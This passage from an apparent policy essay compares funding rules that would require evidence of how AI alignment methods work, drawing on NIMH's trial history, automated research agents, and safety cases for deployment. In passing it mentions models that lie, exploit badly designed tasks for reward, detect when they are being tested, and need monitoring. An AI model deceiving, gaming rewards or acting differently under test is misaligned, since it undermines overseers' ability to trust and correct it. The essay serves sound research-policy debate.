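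Measuring mechanism can be useful even when funding doesn't depend on the result, and NIMH's record is more encouraging on this point. The Just Do You trial showed the programme's developers which beliefs it had changed and which it had not. Brain scans of a minority of VENTURA's patients could have made its failure much easier to interpret.

Teams might add a superficial probe just to satisfy reviewers. Critics say something similar happens in NIMH psychotherapy trials, although they have little systematic evidence. A funder could ask the team to record its prediction before training, as the automated agents did with their short papers, and to publish the result whatever it is. The funder would also need to exempt projects with no internal target, and teams that work on commercial models and can't read the activations. Without the second exemption, the rule would push academics towards smaller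 open-weight models, which may not share the faults of the most capable models.

### Reserving part of the budget

A funder could instead spend 20% of its £12 million on studying mechanism and give out the rest as before. That would leave £9.6 million for 16 ordinary grants, four of which would produce working methods. The deception team would only have to give the funder a copy of its trained model. Specialists elsewhere would build probes that many teams could use, and investigate the methods that had done best.

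NIMH's history supports this arrangement only indirectly. The FAST-PS team developed its imaging method before testing a drug, and other researchers could then use the method. NIMH's drug trials became much rarer after it applied its rule to nearly everything, though the rule was only one possible cause. A fixed share limits how much other work a mistaken policy can displace.

The automated agents strengthen the case for a reserve. They tried 1,601 methods, and each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers paid people. Explaining all of those methods would waste money, but explaining the ten winners would be manageable. If agents make promising methods cheap, funders will have plenty of candidates but much less evidence about which ones will last. Independent investigators would also have no reason to favor a method. Their main weakness is that their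 explanation might arrive after developers have adopted the method.

### Waiting until deployment

Under the last rule, the team could develop its method on behavioural evidence alone, but a developer that wanted to rely on the method in a public model would have to show why it should keep working. This would leave early research unrestricted and require the evidence when mistakes could do the most harm. The Alzheimer's drug tarenflurbil shows the appeal of requiring evidence at that stage, because it went into a large trial despite early evidence that it missed its target.

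The natural place for such evidence is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) addresses the earlier decision to continue training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

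Its recommendations are mostly about process and behaviour. OpenAI wants developers to review training data, avoid rewarding models for exploiting badly designed tasks, contain and monitor agents, and keep records that nobody can alter. It also wants them to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block progress, and to look for the root causes of misalignment incidents. Those last two come closest to evidence of mechanism, but a developer could follow them without explaining how its alignment training works. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to deployment, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. Reviewers assess whether alignment, monitoring and other protections are sufficient in combination, so a developer might offset a poorly understood training method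 with tighter monitoring.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making deployment the main checkpoint because a model can be dangerous before its release, for example if someone steals the research behind it. He also argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and he expects that they would approve dangerous models.

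His second objection applies even more strongly to evidence of mechanism. The deception team could show that its probe's reading changed and that the model lied again when the team restored the old representation, but this would cover only one route to deception. Auditors who demanded a complete explanation would have to block every capable model. To accept a partial one, they would need a standard for how complete it must be, and NIMH's trials don't supply one. Drug regulators approved xanomeline-trospium after large trials of its effect on symptoms, but testing outcomes this way works less well for an AI model that may detect the test.

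A grant funder also has no authority over deployment. Only the developer, or a government with power over it, can block a model's release. But the funder can require the team to publish its probe and its trained models, so that the evidence is available when a developer wants to use the method.
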